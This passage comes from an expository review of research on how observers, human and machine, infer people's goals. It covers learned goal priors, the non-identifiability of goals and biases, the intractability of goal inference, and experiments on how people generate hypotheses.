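φ is a list of 89 features of the program, such as its size, whether any condition is redundant, and whether participants had ever managed anything similar during recorded play. θ holds a weight for each feature. To learn the weights, the researchers needed bad games as well as good ones, so they made 1,024 damaged copies of each game by deleting a random piece and regrowing it at random from the grammar. They then adjusted the weights so that real games scored higher than damaged ones. An observer could turn such a score into a prior with the familiar exponential rule, P(goal) ∝ exp(f(goal)).

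To generate new games, they used an evolutionary search with an archive of 2,000 slots. Each slot holds a different kind of game, defined by features such as how many ball-throwing objectives it has. The search works as follows:

1. Put some random programs from the grammar into the archive. None of the 98 human games goes in.
2. Pick a game and change part of it, or splice in a piece of another game.
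3. Keep the result if its slot is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there.

Another 100 people rated human-made and generated games without knowing which were which. Ratings of generated games from slots that also contained a human-made game did not differ significantly from those of human-made games on any of seven scales, including fun, creativity and human-likeness. Generated games from the other slots seemed less human-like, harder to understand and less fun than human-made ones. One game from these other slots awarded 40 points for each dodgeball in a bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in the bin.

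This is an impressive result from so few examples, but the human games filled only 47 of the 2,000 slots. The raters also did not agree much, which makes small differences hard to detect. Games with higher fitness scores tended to seem more fun and human-like but less creative. The researchers suspect that the function gives its highest scores to the most typical games.

The model is some way from a prior for everyday requests. The participants invented games because researchers asked them to, not to meet a practical need. More fundamentally, the fitness function separates sensible goals from garbled ones but doesn't measure how common a goal is. Booking a dentist's appointment and learning the oboe are both sensible goals, but an assistant will be asked about the first far more often. The generated games can't supply these frequencies either, because the search is designed to spread the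 games across the slots.

The model also does not represent differences between individuals, because each participant contributed only one game and the researchers fitted one function to everybody. Nor does it explicitly account for the effort of thinking up or remembering a long goal. Some goals, such as wanting to do well in school, are hard to express as programs. The researchers suggest using goal programs as a prior for inferring people's goals, but leave this to future work.

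### Separating what someone wants from how they err

Every prior so far concerns only goals and relies on a separate assumption about how people act on them, such as the exponential rule. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens if an observer has to infer both the goals and how people act on them from behaviour. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns an agent's reward function into actions, including every bias and mistake. To make the observer's task much easier, they assume it already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

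Even this is not enough. Suppose the friend makes tea whenever they are tired. Here are four ways to divide that behaviour into a goal and a planner.

| Reading | What the friend wants | How the friend plans |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Tea when tired | Fairly well, with some lapses |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Makes these movements whatever the goal |
| Literal | To make exactly these movements | Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward |
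| Reversed | To avoid tea when tired | Pursues the opposite of every goal |

All four readings predict the same movements in every situation, so no further observation of the friend can separate them. Preferring the simplest reading, as the length prior does, can't favour the sensible one by much. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the goal and planner together. That program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour, because running the planner on the goal produces the behaviour. The indifferent and literal readings add only a few symbols to that description, so they are close to the shortest possible. The reversed reading is the sensible one with two minus signs added. An observer who gave the sensible and reversed readings equal weight could not help the friend, because anything good under one would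 be equally bad under the other.

The argument is stronger against the reversed reading than against the other two. "Close to the shortest" allows for a constant, and if each bit halves the probability, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The sensible reading could therefore still be much more likely than the others if it were the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. A 2018 NeurIPS reviewer called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, then raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation.

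The shortest way to generate a person's behaviour may be to work it out from their goals and planning habits. The indifferent reading would then have to contain the sensible one and would be slightly longer. Nobody can compute these lengths, so the question remains open. The answer doesn't affect the reversed reading. If the sensible reading is shorter than the reversed one, that is largely because the programming language makes "choose the best" easier to write than "choose the worst", which is again a choice of vocabulary.

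Two readings of someone's goals can predict the same behaviour but call for opposite kinds of help, so a helper needs more than predictions. Physicists manage well enough even though, for any theory, they could write down a contorted one with identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, notes that either theory will do for prediction.

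Evidence from inside the agent might help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. If her reasoning were a program with clearly labelled variables, a reader could tell which, but only by assuming that the labels mean what they appear to mean.

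### What observers assume about the agent

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not get from observation alone. A full prior therefore covers planners as well as goals:

P(goal, planner | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, planner) × P(goal) × P(planner)

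(This version assumes that the two are independent beforehand.)

Some of these assumptions appear early in life. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), infants saw an agent reach two goals equally often but work harder for one of them. They expected the agent to prefer that goal. This inference makes sense only if the agent weighs effort against reward, because under the reversed reading, working harder for a goal would be a sign of disliking it.

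Adults adjust their assumptions to the individual. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, found that people quickly learn an agent's peculiar way of moving and discount it when they interpret the agent's actions. In a second experiment, participants explained superfluous movements in their own words. Whether they mentioned a goal depended on how efficient the movement was for that agent, not on its objective efficiency. For example, a bend in a neighbour's path suggests that they have seen something if they normally walk straight, but means little if they always weave along the pavement.

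This is a good reply to the claim that the Occam argument makes goal inference hopeless, but it does not refute the argument. The neighbour might love weaving. Observers who discount the weaving assume that what a person always does is a habit and that departures from it have a purpose. That assumption is usually sensible, but they cannot confirm it from the neighbour's movements.

Machines need similar assumptions, and several groups have tried to make them less rigid. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found that overestimating people's rationality can make estimates of what they want much less accurate, and that fitting the rationality parameter to human data helps even when people have systematic biases. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) model errors as the result of limited computation rather than random noise, and infer each agent's limit together with its goal.

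Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, went further and trained a neural network to imitate the planner itself. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or had wanted to finish even later. To get around the Occam result, Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that it plans fairly well or that the observer knows its goal in some of the tasks. In tests with simulated agents, learning the planner sometimes beat assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracy as a planner worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them.

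Some errors cannot be detected from behaviour. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns which ones succeed. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes. The user sees it succeed 60% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). Biechy and colleagues proved that this user acts exactly like an unbiased user whose options actually succeed at the rates the biased user perceives, provided that both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user they are watching.

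Confirmation bias is easier to expose if the observer can intervene. When the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user abandons it, while a user who explains away failures of a favourite option keeps choosing it. This test can miss a user who misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate, because one who never mistakes a failure for a success will see every forced failure correctly.

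## Why checking every possible goal takes too long

An observer who has a goal grammar, a prior and a model of how people plan still has to calculate the posterior. An exact calculation requires the likelihood of every goal in the hypothesis space. The time this takes depends on how many goals there are and how long each one takes to evaluate.

### From one goal to trillions

The value of an action, Q, depends on the goal, so the observer has to simulate a separate plan for each goal and update it as the agent moves.

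Planning is often a hard problem in its own right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep it manageable by assuming that the agent does only a limited amount of planning at each step, so the observer has to simulate only that much. The total work then grows in proportion to

G × B × T

where G is the number of goals, B is the planning budget (for example, the number of rounds of search per step) and T is the number of time steps. With 800 goals, a budget of 100 and 15 steps, this comes to 1.2 million units of work. A computer can handle that easily. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran exact inference over as many as 807 words in their version of the task with lettered blocks.

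The work grows in proportion to the number of goals, but that number can grow exponentially. In the block task, it stays lower because most strings of letters are not English words, but a goal grammar has no such filter. The table uses the grammar with three places and three connectives, keeps the budget at 100 and the steps at 15, and assumes a computer that does a billion units of work per second.

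| Places mentioned | Written goals | Units of work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 275,562 | 4.1 × 10^8 | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 | 5.7 × 10^12 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 98 days |
| 15 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 9 million years |

Neither removing duplicate expressions nor using faster hardware helps much. At this rate of growth, a computer a thousand times faster could handle goals with about two more places in the same time.

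These figures are for an observer who checks goals one at a time. A better algorithm might find the most probable goal without checking them all, as people can find a name in a phone book without reading every page.

### Problems with no fast general solution

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare an algorithm that needs n² steps with one that needs 2^n. For an input of size 20, the first takes 4 milliseconds and the second about 10 seconds. For size 50, the times are 25 milliseconds and roughly 357 years.

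NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though this is unproved. An algorithm may still solve many inputs of an NP-hard problem quickly, even if it can't solve all of them quickly.

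The maze models of Baker and colleagues are tractable, but they assume the agent pursues only one goal at a time, or one subgoal on the way to a final goal, as Blokpoel (2010) points out in the master's thesis *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*. People often recognise several goals at once. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble, then watches him reject a sour apple and eat a chocolate bar. She concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet.

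Blokpoel proved that inferring such combinations is NP-hard. The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is also NP-hard. Each puzzle is a list of conditions with up to three ways to satisfy each one, and the task is to determine whether any set of yes-or-no answers satisfies them all. Observed actions can create the same kind of puzzle. For instance, taking a mug from the cupboard might make sense only if the friend wants tea, wants soup or does not want a cold drink. Every further action adds a condition, and changing an answer to satisfy one condition can violate another. Blokpoel showed how to translate any 3-SAT puzzle into a set of possible goals and observed actions, so a fast method for every case of goal inference would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

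### Which limits make the problem easier

Some NP-hard problems become manageable when a particular feature of the input stays small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature k if some algorithm solves it in a time proportional to

f(k) × n^c

where n is the size of the input and c is a constant. The function f may grow explosively, but it depends only on k. If the cost is 2^k × n², an input of size 1,000 takes 32 million steps when k is 5 and about 10^36 steps when k is 100.

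Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, looked for features of this kind. Their model describes the agent's goals with goal variables, each with a set of possible values. In the mother and son example, one variable could be how much hunger the son wants to satisfy (a little, some or a lot) and another could be whether he wants something sweet (yes or no). The table gives their main results, as summarised by Zeppi and Blokpoel. Ambiguity here means 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most probable combination of goals.

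| Features that stay small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, available actions and goal variables | No |
| Observed actions, available actions and values per goal variable | No |
| Goal variables and values per goal variable | Yes |
| Ambiguity and values per goal variable | Yes |

According to these results, goal inference can be hard even when the agent does only a few things, has few options at each step, and has a limit on either the number of goal variables or the number of values each can take, but not both. Forty yes-or-no variables allow about a trillion combinations, and so do three variables with 10,000 values each. If both are limited, the observer can check every combination.

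Low ambiguity helps because a search can drop partial combinations that are already too improbable to lead to the best explanation. But ambiguity is often high at the start of an observation, when people already make confident guesses. In the kitchen example, the best explanation had a probability of only 0.44 after the friend opened the drawer, so the ambiguity was 0.56.

Every known tractable case limits the number of values per goal variable. Blokpoel's thesis reported that either a small number of simultaneous goals or low ambiguity would be enough for tractability, but the supplementary proofs for a paper of the same title, by Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, assume that every variable has a bounded number of values. Zeppi and Blokpoel call this limit necessary for tractability, which slightly overstates the results, because they also note that the case where only ambiguity is low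 is still unsettled.

This is a problem for compositional goals. An observer could treat the whole goal as one variable, but a grammar gives that variable an unlimited number of values. Splitting the goal into parts leaves each variable with few values but creates many variables. The proofs are about networks of goal variables rather than grammars, so a particular grammar might have structure that makes the search easier, though the results don't guarantee it.

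The difficulty remains when the agent is trying to be understood. In *Intentional communication* (2011), van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues consider a sender who wants to convey a message while pursuing practical goals, such as a driver who signals to another car that its lights are off while trying to stay on the road. The receiver's problem is NP-hard, and an unambiguous signal alone does not make it tractable. To work out how probable a message is, the receiver has to allow for every combination of practical goals that might also explain the sender's movements. The problem becomes tractable if the sender has few practical goals and either few messages to convey or a clear signal. This analysis does not treat the number of values per goal as a separate feature. Choosing a good signal is even harder, because the sender has to search through possible action sequences and predict how the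 receiver would interpret each one.

### Whether a rough answer is easier to find

Perhaps people manage by settling for an approximate answer. Kwisthout and van Rooij (2013), in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, distinguish three meanings of "approximate". The table illustrates them for a case where the most probable goal, tea with milk and a biscuit, has a probability of 0.30.

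| Kind of approximation | What the observer finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A goal that is almost as probable as the best one | Orange juice and toast, with a probability of 0.29 |
| Structure | A goal that resembles the best one | Tea with milk and a scone, with a probability of 0.01 |
| Expectation | The best goal itself, most of the time | Tea with milk and a biscuit, on 95 attempts out of 100 |

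An answer can be mostly right even when the goal it names was very improbable. For example, if the friend wants tea with milk and a biscuit, a host who brings tea with milk and a scone has got only the scone wrong, while a host who brings orange juice and toast has got everything wrong.

Without limits on the input, approximate Bayesian inference is generally as intractable as exact inference, in all three senses. Blokpoel's translation of 3-SAT helps to explain why. In that construction, a combination of goals that leaves even one action unexplained has a probability of zero, so even finding a combination with a probability above zero means solving the whole puzzle. The exponential rule never produces a probability of exactly zero, but with a high β, one unexplained action can be improbable enough to have nearly the same effect.

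Hard problems differ in how well they can be approximated. Kwisthout and van Rooij mention the knapsack problem, in which the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. A polynomial-time algorithm can get within any desired margin of the best answer. No such algorithm exists for finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution. Anyone who says that people approximate an intractable calculation therefore has to show that the calculation can be approximated. Successful computer simulations are not enough. Van Rooij and colleagues note in their work on communication that such simulations show only that a method works on inputs with certain special properties.

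### Behaving "as if" one had done the calculation

The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford have argued that intractability is not a problem for rational models, because these models describe people's behaviour without implying that anyone does the calculations. A bird's wing is close to an optimal aerodynamic design, but the bird did not calculate its shape. On this view, people may behave as if they had applied Bayes' rule.

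van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, examine five things that "as if" could mean and argue that none of them removes the problem:

- The brain might use a physical process other than computation. But no known physical process solves NP-hard problems efficiently, and claims that soap bubbles or folding proteins do so have not held up.
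- The computation might be unconscious, or unlike anything a statistician would write down. NP-hardness applies to every algorithm, whatever form it takes.
- Evolution or learning might have worked out the answers in advance. This could cover some familiar situations, but people also cope with an unlimited range of new ones.
- People might use rules of thumb. These give different answers from the rational model for infinitely many inputs, so the rules, rather than the model, would describe what people do.
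- People might approximate the rational answer, which is usually intractable too.

The objection to rules of thumb matters less to someone who only wants good predictions. If a rule of thumb agrees with Bayes' rule in nearly every situation that comes up, the Bayesian model will still predict people's judgments well. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that an intractable model can be a useful working hypothesis, but object to treating it as the final explanation.

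They suggest a better use of the bird analogy, in which birds fly well in normal weather but not in a violent storm whose winds shift in arbitrarily complex ways. Similarly, people may infer goals quickly in ordinary situations because those situations lack the features that make the general problem intractable. People's answers would then match those of exact inference in ordinary situations and differ in other situations.

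### Showing that ordinary situations are easier

This is a plausible reply, since nobody chooses what to have for breakfast in order to set a logic puzzle. But it needs support. Kwisthout and van Rooij ask anyone who claims that approximation makes a Bayesian model tractable to provide four things:

1. a precise definition of "approximate"
2. if the approximation is itself NP-hard, a list of features that are supposed to stay small in the situations that people handle well
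3. a proof that the approximation is tractable when those features are small
4. evidence or arguments that they really are small in those situations

In their example, an observer doesn't know whether the friend has already eaten or is expecting guests. The observer wants the explanation that is best in the largest number of possible cases. An algorithm can fill in the unknown facts at random, find the best explanation for that case, repeat this several times and choose the explanation that is best most often.

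Each round takes time proportional to c^w × n, where c is the largest number of values any variable can take and n is the number of variables. The exponent w is the treewidth, which roughly measures how tangled the connections between the variables are. With three values per variable, c^w is 27 for a treewidth of 3 and about 3.5 billion for a treewidth of 20.

The number of rounds needed depends on how often the unknown facts change the answer. Suppose there are only two candidate explanations, and one wins in 90% of cases. A majority vote over five rounds then picks the other less than 1% of the time. If it wins in only 51% of cases, the observer needs more than 13,000 rounds to be that reliable.

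Kwisthout and van Rooij conclude that this approximation is tractable when the variables have few values, the treewidth is low and the unknown facts seldom matter. The exact calculation is still intractable under the same conditions, so approximating helps. The evidence that human beliefs meet these conditions is weak. For low treewidth, Kwisthout and van Rooij rely on an argument from machine learning, where limiting treewidth helps to prevent overfitting. They knew of no experiments confirming that unknown facts seldom matter, only theoretical work suggesting it.

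Experiments can test this kind of claim. In *The Computational Challenges of Pursuing Multiple Goals*, Reichman, Lieder and colleagues studied how people choose a set of means that will achieve several goals. The problem is thought to be intractable in general, but a computer can efficiently approximate a solution when the network connecting means to goals resembles a tree. In six experiments, people also did better when the network was more tree-like. These participants were pursuing goals rather than inferring them. For goal inference, Blokpoel proposed measuring whether people slow down as the actions they watch become more ambiguous.

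### Whether shared culture narrows the options

Culture might keep ordinary situations easy. According to the mindshaping hypothesis, which the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has developed, people make one another easier to understand by imitating each other, teaching their children and enforcing norms. Zeppi and Blokpoel asked which of the five features from the 2013 analysis such mechanisms could keep small.

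| Feature | How culture might limit it |
|---|---|
| Observed actions | Rituals may reduce the number of actions people perform, but only in some situations |
| Available actions | Imitation and teaching may pass on a limited stock of behaviours |
| Goal variables | Habits and rituals may lead people to pursue fewer goals at once |
| Ambiguity | Norms and teaching may tie actions more closely to particular goals |
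| Values per goal variable | No known mechanism |

Culture could therefore meet one of the two conditions in either tractable combination, by limiting the number of goal variables or by reducing ambiguity. Both combinations also need a limit on the values each variable can take, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no cultural mechanism that provides it. Shared goals do not provide it, because people could share an infinitely large set of goals. The analysis is conceptual and includes no measurements of real communities, and Zeppi and Blokpoel present it as a first attempt that may have missed some effects.

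The customs of a particular place make some goals improbable, but they don't rule them out. People at a bus stop are usually waiting for a bus, but someone there may be sheltering from the rain or waiting to meet a friend. An observer who leaves these goals out to save time has in effect given them a prior of zero.

Zeppi and Blokpoel also consider whether a mental process might pick out a few relevant goals before the inference begins. That process would have to recognise which goals are relevant without first examining them all, a problem that philosophers and AI researchers have long found very hard.

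## How people think of possible explanations

People come up with a few plausible explanations without first going through all the others. Psychologists have studied how people do this, though often using hidden objects and abstract rules rather than goals. They distinguish between generating hypotheses and evaluating how well each one explains the evidence.

### Finding an answer and recognising it

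Someone can be good at evaluating explanations and still miss the right one. Dasgupta's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who began with the common assumption that planets move in circles. He tried an oval and rejected it, then worked for another seven years before he tried an ellipse.

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, describe a more general contrast. People's inferences come close to Bayes' rule in tasks that list the candidate hypotheses, as the maze experiments did. They deviate from it systematically in tasks where people have to produce their own. (A list isn't always enough. People also make mistakes with artificial problems about balls drawn from urns.)

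In *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010) tried to change which explanations people thought of without changing how plausible people found them. Forty students read a story about teachers who wanted to predict which of two children would win a game. In one version, the teachers succeeded by ordering the children by height. In the other, they ordered them by shirt colour, which suggests no obvious ranking.

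The students then saw blocks that sometimes lit up when they interacted. The hidden rule was that the blocks had an order of strength, and a stronger block always lit a weaker one. Students first described the rule in their own words, then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, four rules supplied by the experimenters.

| | Height story | Shirt-colour story |
|---|---|---|
| Students who stated the right rule | 65% | 35% |
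| Average rating of the right rule | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Average rating of the wrong rules | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The height story seems to have helped students think of an ordering, but it didn't make the ordering more convincing once they saw it. Even students who hadn't found the right rule rated it at 4.9, compared with 3.3 for the wrong ones. But the groups were small, so the study could have missed a small effect on the ratings. The difference in stated rules, 13 students against 7, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who read the height story also made better predictions about the blocks, and that difference was significant.

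Bonawitz and Griffiths also worked out what happens if a researcher ignores generation. Suppose a person thinks of each hypothesis h with probability q(h), then applies Bayes' rule only to the hypotheses that came to mind. If they think of enough of them, their answers will approximate those of someone who considered every hypothesis but had a different prior:

apparent prior(h) ∝ p(h) × q(h)

Here p(h) is how plausible the person finds the hypothesis. If people find tea and soup equally plausible as goals but think of tea three times as often, a researcher who works backwards from their guesses will conclude that people find tea three times as plausible. The difference would disappear if the researcher listed both goals for people. A prior estimated from open-ended guesses may therefore partly measure which goals are easy to think of.

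### A walk from one hypothesis to the next

Dasgupta and colleagues propose that people explore a large hypothesis space in small steps:

1. Start with a hypothesis that the question mentions. If it mentions none, draw one from the prior.
2. Think of another hypothesis, usually one similar to the current one.
3. Multiply prior by likelihood for each of the two. If the new hypothesis has the higher product, move to it. If it has the lower product, move with a probability equal to the new product divided by the current one, and otherwise stay.
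4. Repeat, and judge the probability of each hypothesis by the share of steps spent on it.

For example, if the products are 0.12 for the new hypothesis and 0.48 for the current one, the person moves one time in four. They compare only two hypotheses at a time, so they never need the sum over the whole hypothesis space. This standard statistical method is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. If the walk is long enough, the shares match the exact posterior, but hard problems can require an impractically long walk.

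Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that people stop early because thinking takes time and effort. A short walk stays close to where it began, because each new hypothesis resembles the current one and the person often keeps the current one. The thesis uses this to explain an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people saw a wheel stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had seen 10 gave lower estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

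### Why an example can raise or lower an estimate

A friend looking at a photo might say that it contains a table and ask how likely it is to also contain an object beginning with C. The friend could instead ask about "a chair, a curtain or any other object beginning with C", or "a cow, a canoe or any other object beginning with C". All three questions have the same correct answer, but in the experiments people tended to give higher estimates when the question named typical examples and lower ones when it named untypical examples.

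A simplified case shows how a short walk produces both effects. Suppose the photo contains one other object, which is a chair with probability 0.50, a lamp with 0.24, a rug with 0.24 or a cow with 0.02. The correct answer is 52%. At each step, the person considers one of the other three possibilities at random and follows the rule for moving or staying.

Someone who starts with the chair often stays there because every alternative is less probable, while someone who starts with the cow always moves because every alternative is more probable. Two of the three alternatives to the cow don't begin with C. The table shows how likely the person is to be thinking of an object beginning with C after each step.

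| Steps taken | Started with the chair | Started with the cow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 47% |
| 3 | 54% | 50% |

If the person stops after three steps and ignores the starting point, the average estimate is 60% when the walk starts at the chair and 43% when it starts at the cow. Both averages get closer to 52% as the walk continues. When the question names no examples, the starting point varies, so the average estimate usually falls between the two.

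The cow example is more informative. Several earlier models assumed that people retrieve a few hypotheses from memory and add up the ones that fit. In these models, naming an example adds one more hypothesis, so it can raise the estimate but never lower it.

The walk also explains why weak evidence for a hypothesis can lower people's estimate of its probability. In one of Dasgupta's simulations, a patient has a fever, nausea and fatigue, and the task is to estimate the probability that a gastrointestinal disease is responsible. Learning that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer should raise the estimate slightly, since it raises the prior for stomach cancer from 0.05 to 0.06. But it also makes the walk start from an improbable disease and soon leave the gastrointestinal group, so the estimate falls. Other researchers had already found that people make this kind of mistake.

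### Testing the account

Dasgupta describes four online experiments with questions like the one about the table, which participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated the correct answers from a database of real scenes with labelled objects. The last column of the table gives the number of steps at which the model best fitted people's answers.

| Experiment | People | Typical examples | Untypical examples | Steps |
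|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (20 seconds to answer) | 59 | Raised estimates | Lowered estimates | 230 |
| Changing the visible object | 180 | No reliable effect | Lowered estimates | 230 |
| Time pressure (5 seconds, more pay for speed) | 62 | Raised estimates | Lowered estimates | 170 |
| Mental load (remembering three digits) | 69 | Raised estimates | Lowered estimates | 110 |

In the experiment that changed the visible object, the same examples were typical for one object and untypical for another. A crosswalk is typical in a photo with a road and untypical in one with a sink, while the reverse is true of a coffee maker. The effect of the examples depended on the visible object, so people weren't simply reacting to how common a coffee maker is. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.96, but the researchers had chosen its two free parameters partly to fit those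 answers.

Time pressure and mental load should shorten the walk and so strengthen both effects. The evidence is mixed. Under time pressure, the effects were about the same size overall as in the framing experiment. Typical examples had a larger effect among the faster half of the answers, but untypical ones did not. Mental load strengthened the effect of untypical examples but not that of typical ones. The estimated number of steps fell as predicted, although the estimate under time pressure is so imprecise that it overlaps with the original estimate. The experiments also differed in their participants and payments.

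Many of the 230 steps in 20 seconds are repeats, because the model counts a hypothesis again each time the person stays with it.

One answer can also influence the next. In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2017), 84 people first answered a question about, say, objects beginning with C, then one about objects beginning with C or R. The second question named no examples, but people still gave lower estimates on it if the first had named untypical ones. Typical examples had no reliable lasting effect. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that people save effort by reusing earlier work.

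### Building a rule from an example

In *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*, Bramley, Rothe and colleagues (2018) studied how people come up with rules they have never considered before. Drawing rules at random from a grammar and keeping the ones that fit the evidence would waste a lot of effort. About 20% of the rules from the researchers' grammar were true of every possible scene, such as "all cones are red or not red", and another 15% could never be true. Many of the rest contradicted what the learner had already seen.

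The researchers' alternative builds rules from a scene that is known to follow the hidden rule:

1. Pick an object in the scene, such as a blue cone.
2. Describe one of its features: "it is blue".
3. Possibly add another feature: "it is blue and small".
4. Check how many objects fit the description, and turn the result into a rule: "there is exactly one small blue cone".

Every rule built this way is true of at least one positive example. The method can also start from a relation between two objects, such as one touching the other.

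Thirty people played an online game based on Zendo, a puzzle game about finding hidden rules. For each of ten rules, they saw one arrangement of coloured cones that followed it. They then built seven arrangements of their own, finding out after each one whether it followed the rule, and finally predicted which of eight new arrangements followed it. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worst on the rule "all are blue or small".

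The example-based model predicted people's choices better overall than the grammar-based one. However, a random-guessing model was the best fit for 17 of the 30 people, compared with 10 for the example-based model and 3 for the grammar-based one. The evidence about how people think is therefore weak, and it is also indirect because the analysis used people's predictions rather than the rules they wrote down.

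The evidence that the method saves work is stronger. When each model could start with only 1, 10 or 100 rules, the example-based model made more accurate predictions. With 10,000, the grammar-based model was slightly more accurate, at 72% against 70%. So starting from examples is most useful to someone who can consider only a few possibilities.

### How quickly people think of goals

*Is There a Hierarchy of Social Inferences?* (Malle and Holbrook, 2012) measured how readily people infer goals compared with other things about a person. In the first study, 36 students read short descriptions of behaviour. After each one, a cue word prompted them to say whether they had inferred, for example, the person's goal or a personality trait. If they said yes to a goal or trait, they had to describe it in their own words.

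| What students inferred | Answered yes | Average time for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| The action was intentional | 84% | 1.57 seconds |
| A goal | 82% | 1.64 seconds |
| What the person was thinking | 69% | 1.70 seconds |
| A personality trait | 46% | 1.80 seconds |

A second study with 47 students found a similar order, but the order depends on the behaviour. A third of the descriptions came from earlier research on personality and strongly suggested a trait. For these, students in the first study inferred traits about as often as goals (70% and 72%) and no more slowly. Another third strongly suggested a goal, and most of these came from *Automatic goal inferences* (2005).

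Students in these studies knew they might have to name a goal, but other experiments suggest that people infer goals even when nobody asks them to. *Spontaneous Goal Inferences are often Inferred Faster than Spontaneous Trait Inferences* (2012) used a memory test in which participants judged whether words had appeared in a text. Readers who have inferred a goal may wrongly remember having read the word for it. Participants showed signs of inferring goals even when they had to respond within 350 milliseconds, but they showed signs of inferring traits only when there was no deadline and the behaviour also implied a goal.

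Recordings of brain activity also suggest that this process is fast. Van Der Cruyssen, Van Duynslaeger and colleagues (2009), in *ERP time course and brain areas of spontaneous and intentional goal inferences*, asked people to read sentences that implied a goal. The last word of each determined whether the behaviour fitted that goal. When the behaviour was irrelevant to the goal, readers showed a stronger brain response of a kind that typically occurs about 200 milliseconds after a word.

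People spontaneously infer goals, and Kruse and Degner (2021), in *Spontaneous state inferences*, found evidence that they also spontaneously infer a person's temporary states. Texts written to imply a particular goal make that goal easy to think of, so the results show that an obvious goal comes to mind very quickly, but not that people can find an unusual one just as fast.

### From scenes and rules to goals

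The separation between generating explanations and evaluating them probably applies to goals too. An observer might never think that the friend at the drawer wants a headache tablet, yet find the idea convincing once someone suggests it. *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains* (Siegel, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, provides some evidence about evaluation. Siegel built a cooking task called Recipe-Graph and found that people's predictions of goals correlated with those of Bayesian models. These models score how consistent the evidence is with goals they are given, so the result reveals less about how people think of possible goals.

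It is less certain whether observers search by moving from one goal to the next. Dasgupta expects the account to hold only where people can sense which of two hypotheses is more probable without working it out, and everyday goals seem to meet this condition. If the account does hold for them, an observer's first idea, which could be an earlier guess or a stereotype, would have too much influence on a quick judgment. But the account assumes that all the evidence is available at the start, whereas observers see actions one at a time. It also needs a measure of which goals are close together. Making tea resembles making coffee, but it also resembles filling a hot-water bottle, because both begin with the kettle. The scene experiments avoided this problem because the model fitted to them treated all hypotheses as equally close to each other.

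Building hypotheses from examples is harder for goals than for rules. An arrangement that follows a rule is a complete example of it, but a friend who has only opened a drawer has not yet achieved their goal. An observer who relied only on what they saw would conclude that the friend wanted an open drawer. To infer that the friend wanted a headache tablet, the observer has to know what people use the drawer's contents for. A more direct test is to show people an unfinished action and let them name the goal themselves, as in a version of the block task where they guess the word without a list.

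## Proposing goals and testing them against actions

The version of the block task without a word list comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who designed it to test an algorithm. The algorithm generates a few possible goals based on what the agent has just done, then uses inverse planning to check how well each one explains all the actions so far. It is a kind of particle filter, which statisticians and engineers have used since the 1990s to estimate something hidden from a stream of observations, for example a vehicle's position from noisy sensor readings.

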